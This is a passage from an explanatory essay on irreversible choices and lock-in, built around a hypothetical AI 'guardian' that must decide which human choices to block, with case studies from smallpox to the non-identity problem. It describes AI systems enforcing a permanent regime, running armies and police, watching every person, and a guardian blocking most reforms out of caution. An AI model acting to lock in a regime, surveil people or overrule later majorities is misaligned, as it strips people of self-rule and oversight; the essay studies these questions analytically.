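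Researchers first applied this idea to AI systems that might do accidental damage, as in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) by Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. Heitzig and Potham place that paper's method among those that penalise an AI for departing from a baseline. The method measures which options the AI's actions close off, judged from the AI's perspective rather than that of the people around it. This difference would be serious for a guardian. It might easily overthrow a regime that no human could overthrow, so even D could look reversible from its perspective.

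### An objective that measures people's power

Heitzig and Potham measure what people can do instead. Their AI would calculate its objective in steps:

1. For each goal a person might have, it estimates *C*, the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for every step of delay. *C* is zero only if the person has no chance at all.
2. It computes the person's power as *I* = log₂ Σ*C*², adding over all the goals. Squaring makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power.
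3. It combines everybody's power as *P* = −log₂ Σ2^(−*ξI*), adding over people. A larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power.
4. It combines *P* over all future times into a long-term score, with a discount for distant times and extra weight on bad periods and uncertain outcomes.
5. It favours actions with higher scores, but doesn't always take the highest, because its model of the world may be wrong.

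Applied to a single person choosing among constitutions, the formula gives 2 bits when all four are within reach, 1.58 bits when only A, B and C are, and 0 bits under D. It also distinguishes choices that are slow to undo from those that can't be undone. Suppose that delayed goals lose one per cent of their value each year, and that a person living under A needs 30 years to reach any of the other three constitutions. That person's power is 1.40 bits. If the change takes 200 years, it is 0.08 bits, almost as low as under D. Giving so little weight to a 200-year route back seems right for a person who will die within 80 years, but wrong for humanity, which may have a very long time to use it. A guardian that used this formula would therefore need a discount rate close to zero.

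The formula is more cautious about D than a simple count of constitutions. If humanity is treated as one person, and *ξ* and the corresponding settings for time and uncertainty all equal 1, each year's penalty is 2^(−*I*), which is ¼ with four constitutions within reach, ⅓ with three and 1 under D. The formula then favors banning D if people would otherwise spend more than one ninth of the future under it, after discounting, whereas a simple count favors a ban only above one third.

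Heitzig and Potham also consider using the score only as a limit, so that an AI could do anything that didn't reduce people's power below its starting level. They warn that every action might break such a rule. D is an example if the starting level is the power people have while all four constitutions are open, since no policy can keep their power that high.

They tested their expectation that the AI would ask for confirmation on only one worked example, in which a single person orders either A or B and sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. With an error rate of ten per cent and a discount of one per cent per step, the person's *C* is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the AI asks only once. It would ask a more patient person more often. With a discount of 0.01 per cent per step, they estimate that it would need about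 four matching answers.

Both commands in this model end the game, so there is no reversible command to compare them with. The claim that the AI would hesitate more before an irreversible step rests on an informal argument, and Heitzig and Potham left experiments to a companion paper. The model also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, like a slip of the finger. Repeating the question protects people much better from such slips than from shared errors. If 60 per cent of voters believe a false rumour about D, most of them will still believe it when the guardian asks again the next day.

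### How a hard rule could become an unbreakable one

Founders have often declared their rules eternal, but people outside the regime, or disloyal people inside it, could still overturn them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines what ended past regimes and whether the same causes would still end them once AI could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

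Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because it lost a world war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Regimes also change when leaders die and their successors want something different, but an AI need not age. Ageing may matter less than it seems, since Forethought mentions an analysis in which the average dictator would last only four years longer without it. New inventions spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but a regime far stronger than everyone else could survive or prevent such changes. Soldiers and officials sometimes desert a regime, but machines doing their jobs might not.

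To last for millions of years, an institution would first have to preserve its purpose exactly. Written constitutions do this badly, because founders can't write down what they would have thought about situations they never imagined. Forethought suggests storing whole minds instead, either AIs trained on the founders' views or digital copies of the founders' brains, which later officials could consult about new cases. Copying errors would hardly matter if the institution kept several copies and used the majority version. If each copy has an independent one per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority of three copies gets it wrong about three times in ten thousand, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. Keeping the copies on different continents would protect the record from earthquakes and fires.

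The AIs that carry out the purpose would also have to stay loyal to it while they learned about a changing world. For each difficult question, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the arguments in different orders and follow the majority, like a supreme court that always consisted of the founding judges on their first day at work. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it, or even forbid philosophy altogether. Forethought is less certain about this part of the mechanism than about the rest.

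Enforcement would need no human cooperation, because AIs could run the army, the power stations and the police. Forethought considers assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. A hundredfold fall in price, which is within the range Forethought gives for a decade of past progress, would cut this to $7 trillion. A regime could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

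All this assumes that people have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, and that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armies. Forethought argues that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build it. Forethought is most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts stagnation.

AI enforcement could make a constitution effectively permanent even if its text allowed amendments. Suppose that a three-quarters vote can change anything but has a one per cent chance of passing in each generation, and that a revolt, a war or disobedient officials have a 30 per cent chance of ending the constitution in each generation. The chance that it lasts ten generations unchanged is (0.99 × 0.70)¹⁰, or about 2.6 per cent. If AI enforcement prevents revolt, war and disobedience, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per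 cent.

The constitution is still not strictly permanent, because a one per cent chance will come up eventually. But that chance can fall to zero without anyone changing the text. If medicine ends ageing and the founders make up 30 per cent of a stable population, they can block every amendment for as long as they live. Or an AI judge might rule that each proposed amendment betrays the founders' intentions, and no official could ignore the ruling.

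The same technology could also protect the ability to change course. Forethought notes that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. Whether people can leave a constitution that machines enforce therefore depends on whether the machines would obey a later majority that wanted to leave.

### Four questions about any choice

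Ord's definition of lock-in depends on whether a civilisation can still change, so someone has to specify whose ability to change a guardian should consider. Forethought tries to avoid this problem by using predictability instead, and counts a feature of the future as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. This definition suits forecasters better than guardians. Forethought acknowledges the drawback that a society that had thought carefully and was unlikely to change its mind would count as locked in even if it remained completely free to do so.

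A guardian has to protect people's ability to choose, however predictable their choices may be. The people whose abilities count should be those who would live with the result, acting without the guardian's help. It could then ask four questions about any proposal:

1. Do the means of return survive, including the knowledge, materials and institutions that people would need?
2. Do any of these people keep the power to choose to return? An AI ruler that could restore elections but never will doesn't count.
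3. What would returning cost in money, time and lives?
4. Does the choice suppress attempts to return?

A choice closes off the future if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. A choice that is costly to undo does so only if undoing it would take more than people could ever provide. Suppression needs a separate question because it can eventually change the answers to the others. For example, a regime that now only jails reformers may later burn the archives and abolish elections.

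| Choice | Means of return | Power to choose return | Cost | Suppression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | Survive | British voters, if every EU member agrees | Years of talks, perhaps worse terms | None | Costly to reverse |
| A clause that nobody may amend | Survive | The people, outside the amendment procedure | A new constitution or a revolution | Some, through courts | Costly to reverse |
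| The same clause enforced by AI | Survive on paper | Nobody | No price is enough | Complete | Foreclosing |
| A species lost with its genome stored | Survive in part | Whoever holds the genome | Unknown, probably high | None | Costly if the genome is enough, otherwise foreclosing |

About 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016. The EU's treaties allow Britain to apply to rejoin, though it might not recover special terms such as its budget rebate. Leaving was therefore reversible in Verbruggen's functional sense, even if Britain cannot regain exactly the membership it had. A guardian would have no reason to intervene in such a decision, however much people regret it.

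Germans could still replace their whole constitution, lawfully or by revolution, so a clause like Article 79(3) doesn't close off the future, even though it sounds far more permanent than Brexit. It would close off the future if machines enforced every word of it against every later majority. That doesn't show that the clause is bad, since a guardian's own permanent ban on D also closes off the future by the same test.

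The extinct species is the least certain case. In 2003 scientists used frozen cells to clone a Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the newborn died within minutes. Even a healthy clone needs a mother from a related species, somewhere to live and perhaps older animals to learn from. Biologists may solve these problems, but a guardian would have to decide before anyone knew whether they could. Some people would also deny that the new animals replaced the old ones. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when people can do something to restore what they had, but not enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a remedy is enough.

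The four questions can also miss slow changes. Forethought observes that an institution needn't be perfectly stable at the start. It might first secure itself for a few decades and then use that time to secure itself for centuries, so lock-in might not happen on any particular day. A guardian would therefore need to ask the questions about people's whole situation every few years, as well as about each new proposal.

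### Two kinds of mistake

A guardian will sometimes misjudge whether a choice can be reversed. It might ban one that people could have undone, or allow one that permanently closes off future options. The second mistake looks much worse, because the guardian can lift a ban later.

Suppose a reform would benefit people by 1 unit a year if it is reversible, but harm them by 1 unit a year for 10,000 years if it closes off the future. Let *p* be the probability that it closes off the future, and suppose the guardian reviews its bans after 20 years and corrects any mistakes. A wrongful ban then deprives people of 20 units of benefit, and a wrongful permission does 10,000 units of harm. The guardian should block the reform if 10,000*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.2 per cent.

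If the guardian never reviews its bans, a wrongful ban also causes a loss of 10,000 units, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The case for caution therefore depends on the guardian being able to discover its mistakes and willing to correct them. If it wrongly bans a reversible choice and nobody can ever lift the ban, the guardian has itself made a choice that closes off the future.

Even with reviews, a threshold of 0.2 per cent would be hard to live under. Faced with 1,000 reforms that each had a 0.3 per cent chance of closing off the future, the guardian would block all of them to stop about three. Blocking them all would do less harm in this example, because three disasters would do 30,000 units of harm and 997 wrongful bans would do 19,940. But people would have to give up nearly every ambitious reform for 20 years at a time. A guardian could block fewer harmless reforms by investigating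 each proposal more closely before it acted, since with better information it would clear most of them.

The calculation also assumes that bans do no permanent damage, which is often false. Sunstein stresses that people may face irreversible losses whichever way they decide. Cutting coal use slows climate change, for example, but it may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks of their own. Similarly, patients may die while a guardian reviews a medical technology, and lifting the ban afterwards won't bring them back. A guardian therefore has to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, and can't assume that refusal is safe.

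The superintelligence can often avoid both mistakes by keeping a choice reversible instead of blocking it. It could let builders clear a forest only after biologists had stored living samples and set aside enough similar habitat. It could also let people adopt a strict constitution but refuse to enforce its permanence. Such conditions are a burden, but usually a much smaller one than a ban. Except in the case of a rival superintelligence, they can turn a choice that might have closed off the future into one that is only costly to undo.

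## Irreversible choices that are widely welcomed, from ended diseases to renounced weapons

Some irreversible choices are among the best things people have ever done. If a guardian's duty would have required it to block them, whoever wrote the duty made a mistake and must identify which part to change. Eradicating smallpox is the usual example, though it is less final than most people assume.

### Smallpox and its last two homes

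Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. The Atlanta news site SaportaReport cites an estimate of more than 300 million deaths in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a worldwide campaign in 1959 and intensified it in 1967. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, which took far less vaccine than vaccinating everybody. The virus infected only humans and nearly always caused an obvious rash, so the teams could tell when they had finished. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated.

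Even a superintelligence that strictly banned irreversible decisions would have had no reason to stop the campaign to eradicate smallpox, because laboratories still held live virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after catching it in a building that housed one of those laboratories. Destroying all the stocks might have been irreversible, but governments have never done that.

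By the mid-1980s, countries had moved all known stocks of the smallpox virus to two centres, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes how an expert committee proposed destroying them by the end of 1993 and then by June 1995. Scientists objected to the first date, and WHO's board put off discussing the second. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that the World Health Assembly next chose June 1999, subject to a further vote, but then let the two centres keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it authorised "further, temporary" retention. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a stormy debate in 2011, in which the United States and Russia tried to keep the virus and other countries wanted it destroyed. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and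 it will look at the question again by 2029.

Expert opinion reversed over the same period. In September 1994 all ten members of WHO's committee supported destroying the virus, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. By January 1999 five members wanted to destroy it that year, two wanted to destroy it eventually and two wanted to keep it. The consensus of the present advisory committee is to keep it, but that committee exists to oversee research on the virus, so its members may tend to favor continuing the research.

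The two members who wanted to keep the virus in 1999 argued against ruling out useful discoveries that might become possible later. The case for a guardian's duty to protect humanity's future choices rests on the same argument. Their colleagues accepted that such discoveries might be useful but worried more that the virus would escape.

Both supporters and opponents of destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus can cite later events. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in 2018. Research on smallpox has also helped against mpox, a related disease, of which WHO counted 124,753 confirmed cases from 2022 to 2024. But the main evidence that tecovirimat works came from animals infected with other poxviruses, so destroying the stocks might not have prevented its approval. WHO's advisers decided in 2018 that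 further work on vaccines no longer needed live smallpox virus, although most thought that work on drugs still did.

People who wanted the smallpox stocks destroyed had warned about accidents, and in 2014 workers at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials. Six held virus that could still grow, including a strain that nobody had known about. The official list of places that held smallpox had therefore been wrong for decades. Staff destroyed the vials while WHO experts watched.

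In 1998 WHO asked its 191 member states whether the remaining stocks of smallpox virus should be destroyed. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction, four were undecided and one was opposed. The stocks were kept because the Assembly wanted a broader consensus and the countries that held them were hard to overrule. They still exist more than thirty years after the first deadline for destroying them. The case fits Hanson's worry that a temporary delay would become permanent, but it also fits the argument for waiting, since doctors now have smallpox drugs they did not have in 1993.

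The arrangement also relies on governments' continued cooperation. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter released by Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned that leaving would make accidents and misuse more likely. WHO inspectors still visited the American laboratory three months after the withdrawal and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

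### How horsepox changed the question

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta described how they had built a horsepox virus, the largest virus anyone had assembled, from manufactured DNA. Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledged in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method able to assemble horsepox could also produce smallpox, whose genome is about an eighth shorter. Scientists had published that genome in the 1990s. Destroying the last vials of smallpox would therefore make the virus harder to obtain, but people would still be able to make it.

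This weakens both sides' arguments in the old dispute over destroying the stocks. Science would now lose less, because researchers who badly needed the virus could rebuild it, but people would also gain less protection, because someone else could rebuild it too. A guardian that judged decisions by whether they could still be undone would have to class the destruction as hard to reverse rather than irreversible, and would have no reason to prevent it.

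WHO had already prohibited attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, in rules it revised in January 2016. No laboratory except the two official centres may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. Without such rules, smallpox might return.

Eradication also removed widespread immunity to smallpox, which would be hard to restore. Most countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine, and the population is far less protected than it was when the disease was eradicated. The world's stockpiles hold an estimated 600–700 million doses, enough for about one person in twelve.

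### Campaigns that have finished and campaigns that have not

The only other disease people have eradicated is rinderpest, a cattle plague. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa and caused terrible famines. International agencies declared it eradicated in 2011, but dozens of laboratories still had samples. Britain's Pirbright Institute recorded the genomes of its samples and then, in 2019, destroyed its last stocks. A genome on a computer can't infect a cow by accident, but it preserves most of what scientists might want to learn and might let them recreate the virus. A guardian worried about losing an option could ask for a similar record to be made first, instead of forbidding the decision.

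Guinea worm would be harder to bring back than smallpox. People swallow the larvae in water containing tiny infected crustaceans, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. There is no vaccine and no drug that cures it, so health workers filter drinking water and keep patients away from ponds. An estimated 3.5 million people caught it in 1986, and only ten did in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). The main obstacle now is infection in dogs and other animals. The US report *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* lists 664 animal infections in 2024, against 15 human cases. Nobody can build a worm from ordered DNA, so if these campaigns succeed without keeping specimens alive, the worm's extinction will probably be irreversible in a way that smallpox eradication was not, though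 few people will miss it.

Polio shows why people want eradication to be permanent. Wild polio cases worldwide rose from six in 2021 to 99 in 2024, then fell to 52 in 2025 (WHO, 2026). This year is worse than the last. Afghanistan had 50 cases by early November (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026), and Pakistan confirmed its eleventh on 1 December. Afghan officials blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where the wild virus still circulates continuously (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026).

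A guardian could try to compromise by letting people suppress polio almost to nothing but not eradicate it. Every generation would then have to vaccinate more than a hundred million babies a year, and any country that fell into civil war would risk an outbreak. A guardian can often let people have the constitution they want without letting them make it permanent, but permanence is most of what people want from ending a disease.

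### Gene drives against malaria

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa. Some researchers hope to reduce or eliminate the mosquitoes that carry it with a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, while a perfect drive passes to all of them.

If a share *q* of a population's chromosomes carry a perfect, harmless gene drive, and the mosquitoes mate at random, the share without it in the next generation is (1 − *q*)². A drive that starts at one per cent reaches about 72 per cent after seven generations and more than 99 per cent after nine, which could take less than a year. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around one per cent. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou, Andrea Crisanti and colleagues at Imperial College London tested a drive that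 sterilises females that inherit two copies. Their caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a major malaria mosquito, died out within 7 to 11 generations.

Opponents' three main objections are that ecologists might be wrong about the effects of losing the mosquito, that the drive might spread into related species, and that mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release could commit a whole continent. Supporters answer that no other animal is known to depend on this mosquito, that thousands of other mosquito species would remain, and that malaria kills more than a thousand people each day the release is delayed. The dispute has already affected the research. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government shut down the local work of Target Malaria, the best-known project in the field, before it had released any gene-drive mosquitoes there.

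The objection about borders is much stronger than the one about the lost species. Laboratories already breed *Anopheles gambiae*, and a guardian could require them to keep healthy colonies so that people could restock the wild if they came to regret the loss. Researchers have also designed gene drives that die out after several generations, which would allow a trial on an island first. But neither precaution gives people in neighbouring countries a say. Deciding who may authorise a choice that affects everyone is difficult even when the choice can be reversed.

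### Weapons a country can give up and build again

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Workers took the bombs apart and destroyed most of the technical records. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993. International inspectors then checked the accounts and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

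De Klerk's decision to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons was admirable, but it could have been reversed, though with difficulty. The country kept the enriched uranium, under inspection, and its engineers still had whatever they remembered of the work. A later government could probably have built new bombs within a few years.

Diplomats use "irreversible" just as loosely. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 to apply a "principle of irreversibility" to disarmament but have never agreed on what it means. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires members to eliminate their weapons programmes irreversibly, yet it lets a member withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. In practice, disarmament is secure enough when rebuilding takes longer than detecting the attempt and responding to it. If a country needed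 24 months to build a bomb and inspectors noticed after six, other countries would have 18 months to stop it.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. After interviewing American weapons designers, they argued that much of the skill lies in judgement and practice that designers never write down, and that it could disappear if a generation retired without training successors. When the United States refurbished one type of warhead in the 2000s, it found that it had forgotten how to make a material code-named Fogbank, and needed years and tens of millions of dollars to relearn the process. Losing such skills would delay rearmament, but physicists who know that a bomb is possible would probably work out how to build one again.

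A guardian could make disarmament far more permanent than any treaty by watching every reactor and stopping anyone who tried to rearm. Most people would welcome that, though perhaps fewer in Ukraine. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads and might not have managed to keep them, but many Ukrainians now regret a decision that most of the world praised at the time. An option that seems worthless in a safe decade may become valuable later, although a guardian able to prevent rearmament could presumably prevent invasions too.

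### A treaty that nobody may leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) commits most of the world's countries to protect rights such as free speech, religious freedom and voting. It has no withdrawal clause. In August 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving, after a UN body had criticised its record. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other country in the treaty agreed.

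The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained later that year why it thought withdrawal impossible. International law allows a country to leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The drafters had put exit clauses into a closely related agreement on complaints, so they had presumably left one out of the covenant on purpose. The covenant is also not temporary by nature. The Committee added that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when the government changes or the country breaks up.

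This last step resembles Rousseau's remark about children, since a government can't give away what belongs to somebody else. It is persuasive as a moral argument but weaker as a prediction, because the Committee has no means of enforcing it. North Korea submitted another report in 2000 and formally remains a member, but this has benefited its citizens very little.

A second agreement, which abolishes the death penalty, has no exit clause either. The Philippines joined it in 2007. Ten years later its lower house voted to bring back executions for drug crimes, and UN officials objected that the country had no lawful way to do so. The bill failed in the Senate. Many people will be glad it failed, but the UN officials were telling elected legislators that their predecessors had settled the matter for good, as the founders of constitution D would tell their descendants.

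### Three ways to exempt the good cases

A guardian needs some principle that lets people end polio without also letting them install a permanent regime.

One proposal is to count options person by person. A child who dies of smallpox at five loses every choice she would have made later, while eradicating the virus takes one obscure option from everyone else. Suppose smallpox would kill four million people a year and take 40 years of life from each. Ending it then saves 160 million person-years of choice annually. For the loss of the virus to outweigh that in a population of eight billion, it would have to remove more than two per cent of everything each person could do, and it is absurd to think it does.

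However, this sum treats all options as exchangeable, which a regime could exploit. Suppose political choices make up five per cent of what people can do, and D abolishes them but increases everything else by ten per cent through better health and greater wealth. People then have 95 × 1.1 = 104.5 units of choice instead of 100, so D passes. The guardian could block D by giving political choices more weight, but somebody would have to set that weight, and the answer would depend almost entirely on it.

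Another proposal is to protect only options that somebody could reasonably want. Hardly anyone could reasonably want children to catch polio, so the eradication campaign may go ahead. But reasonable scientists want to keep the smallpox stocks, so the guardian would have to protect them for as long as any serious researcher had a use for them. The test also gives no clear answer about nuclear weapons, as Ukraine's case shows.

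The word "reasonably" is a value judgement here, and a regime could easily exploit it. Believers who want to make their faith permanent may sincerely think that no sane person would want to leave it. In most of Europe four centuries ago, respectable opinion held that no decent person could want the freedom to be an atheist. A guardian trained on the opinions of that time would have protected very few of the options that people now value most.

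The last proposal, which many opponents of D already favour, protects only the power to choose again. It would allow people to destroy viruses, mosquitoes and bombs, but not to adopt D, no matter how rich D would make them.

| Choice | Count options per person | Protect options someone could reasonably want | Protect the power to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending polio | Permits | Permits | Permits |
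| Destroying the last smallpox stocks | Depends on the risk of escape | Forbids while research needs them | Permits |
| Eliminating a malaria mosquito | Permits unless the ecological damage is severe | Disputed | Permits |
| Giving up nuclear weapons for good | Permits if it makes war less deadly | Disputed | Permits if the country stays safe from conquest |
| A rights treaty with no exit | Probably permits | Depends on whether anyone could reasonably want out | Permits if it leaves self-rule intact |
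| A permanent regime that makes people richer | May permit | Permits if the judge shares its values | Forbids |

This test is the hardest for a regime to exploit because it depends mostly on a question of fact. Outsiders can check whether voters can remove their rulers much more easily than whether a creed is reasonable. The test still involves a value judgement, because it ranks self-rule above everything else people might lose. It would let one generation kill the last whale or burn the only copies of Homer, as long as elections continued. A guardian could soften this by asking for samples, copies and a delay before such losses, as Pirbright did with rinderpest, without claiming a veto over them.

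A regime might also close subjects to future change one at a time. It could make the official religion permanent, then the ownership of land, then the school curriculum, and point out each time that people still governed themselves in every other respect. After fifty such laws, people would have little left to vote on. The guardian would therefore have to consider all the closed subjects together.

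The superintelligence could also ask what prevents each choice from being reversed. If polio is eradicated, it will stay gone without anyone having to overrule a later majority, though the few people who might try to rebuild it would need to be policed. A permanent religion lasts only if someone is ready to stop a majority that wants to change it. By this standard, the Philippines' ban on executions is closer to the permanent religion than to the eradication of polio, even though it protects people's lives. Anyone who wants to exempt the ban has to base their defense on what it protects rather than on a neutral rule about options.

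## Whether future generations can object to a choice that decides who they will be

Much of the case against letting people adopt constitution D assumes that later generations have a claim against it. But D would affect which people were born, so it is hard to name anyone it harms.

### Parfit's argument

Being born later does not by itself prevent people from objecting to a choice. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the child would have walked through unharmed, so he has harmed that child just as he would harm a child alive today. Some philosophers object that people who don't exist can't have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that they will have rights once they are alive, and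 that what we do now can violate those rights then.

Large political choices affect who is born, unlike the glass, which made no difference to who the child was. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A new policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. According to the encyclopedia, the European Commission found that the EU's student exchange programme, Erasmus, may have led to more than a million births. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks that one or two centuries after a community chooses between two policies, none of its members would have been born if it had chosen the other.

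He then describes a community that must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The people living in those later centuries would still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation, so depletion is worse for nobody who ever lives. Parfit is sure that there is still a moral reason against it, and he calls the problem of explaining that reason the non-identity problem.

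The argument carries over to lock-in. Suppose people adopt D in 2100, and in 2300 a thirty-year-old called Ada is living under it. She is comfortable, but nobody can change the regime. An argument that the founders did her no wrong would go like this:

1. If people had rejected D in 2100, Ada would never have existed.
2. Her life is worth living, so existing under D is no worse for her than never existing.
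3. Adopting D therefore did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. A choice harms a person only if it makes her worse off in this way.
5. A choice wrongs a person only if it harms her.
6. A choice is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.

If the same holds for everyone else alive in 2300, the founders did nothing wrong in binding them. A tyrant could also use this argument if his subjects would rather be alive than never have been born. A few philosophers accept such conclusions, but most look for a false step in the argument.

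| Reply | Step it rejects | Who can complain about D |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal value | 6 | Nobody in particular |
| Harm as falling below a threshold | 4 | Anyone below the threshold |
| Rights that existence does not waive | 5 | Anyone whose rights D violates |
| Claims that belong to a role | 4 or 5 | Whoever fills the role |
| Overlapping generations | 1, for people already alive | Children alive when D begins |
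| Enforcement | 1, for each later act of enforcement | Everyone the regime holds down |

### A worse world without victims

Parfit rejects step 6. He proposes that if two outcomes would have the same number of people, the one where people have a lower quality of life is worse, even if different people would live in each.

Parfit also thinks the identity of the people makes no difference to how bad the outcome is. He imagines a country that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women and so cures a thousand children a year of a handicap. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that a thousand couples a year have different, healthy children. Cancelling the first programme leaves a thousand children a year with a handicap that would have been cured, whereas the children born with the handicap if the second is cancelled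 would otherwise never have existed. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile because cancelling either leaves the same number of people with the handicap. If he is right, changing who would be born doesn't reduce the fault of D's founders.

But his principle is about quality of life. If D made people healthier and richer, the principle might favour it, unless self-rule counts for a great deal in how well a life goes. The answer also depends on how to compare populations of different sizes, such as 20 billion people with a well-being of 60 each under D and 10 billion with 100 each in a free humanity.

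- Adding up well-being favours D, by 1,200 to 1,000 (in billions of units).
- Taking the average favours freedom, by 100 to 60.
- Counting only well-being above some critical level *c* compares 20 × (60 − *c*) with 10 × (100 − *c*), which favours freedom if *c* is above 20.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a serious objection to each method. Ranking futures by total wellbeing can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Ranking them by average wellbeing counts against having a happy child if everyone else is happier still. Using a critical level can rank a future of people with modestly good lives below a future of people whose lives are not worth living. Parfit hoped for a better theory, which he called Theory X, but philosophers still disagree about what it would be. A guardian that judged D by impersonal value would rely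 on whichever method its builders had picked.

Melinda Roberts, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts step 6 but disputes step 3. Before the vote in 2100, Ada had only a tiny chance of ever existing, whatever people decided. If that chance was the same either way, and freedom would have given her a better life, then D was the worse prospect for her. In the population example, however, D doubles the number of people born. If that also doubles Ada's chance of existing, her prospects under D are better by 120 to 100, the same ratio as the totals, and D's founders could claim to have benefited her.

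Impersonal value may give a good reason not to adopt D, but it doesn't give Ada a complaint. She could say that another world, one without her in it, would have been better, but she couldn't say that anybody had treated her badly.

### Harm without being worse off

Lukas Meyer rejects step 4. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, bringing someone into existence below a certain threshold can harm her, even if she could not have existed above it. The act counts as harm only if she would not be in this state had the agent never acted with respect to her and, when the agent can't avoid causing such harm, only if the agent failed to minimize it. Ada then compares her life with the life everyone is owed rather than with never existing.

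Whether D harms the people born under it depends on what the threshold includes. If it consists of food, health and schooling, a prosperous D harms nobody. If it includes a share in self-government, D harms all of them, however rich they are. Opponents get the result they want from the second threshold only because they have built their conclusion into it. They would have to defend it against people who would gladly give up voting for a longer life.

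Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, explains another objection, from the philosopher Axel Gosseries. If one policy would leave everyone very well off and another would leave everyone only moderately well off but still above the threshold, choosing the second does no harm on the threshold account. Unruh replies that being above the threshold can count as a benefit, and that a community can distribute benefits unjustly. This reply could support a complaint against a D that merely leaves its people less free than they might have been, but the complaint would be about unfair shares rather than harm.

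Seana Shiffrin also denies that harm requires a comparison with how someone would otherwise have fared. In her best-known example, a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift hits you. It has harmed you even though you may be better off overall. She distinguishes benefits like the gold from rescue. A doctor may break an unconscious patient's arm to save his life, but nobody may break it to make him richer. Founders who made D permanent to prevent a war of extermination would resemble the doctor, while founders who did it to make their descendants rich would resemble the giver of the gold.

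A serious drawback of Shiffrin's account is that it applies to every birth, because every life contains some pain and nobody consents to being born. She accepts that having a child always imposes some harm on it. People born under a free constitution would then have a complaint too, and only the size of the harm would distinguish their case from Ada's.

### Rights, and the man who was glad to be born

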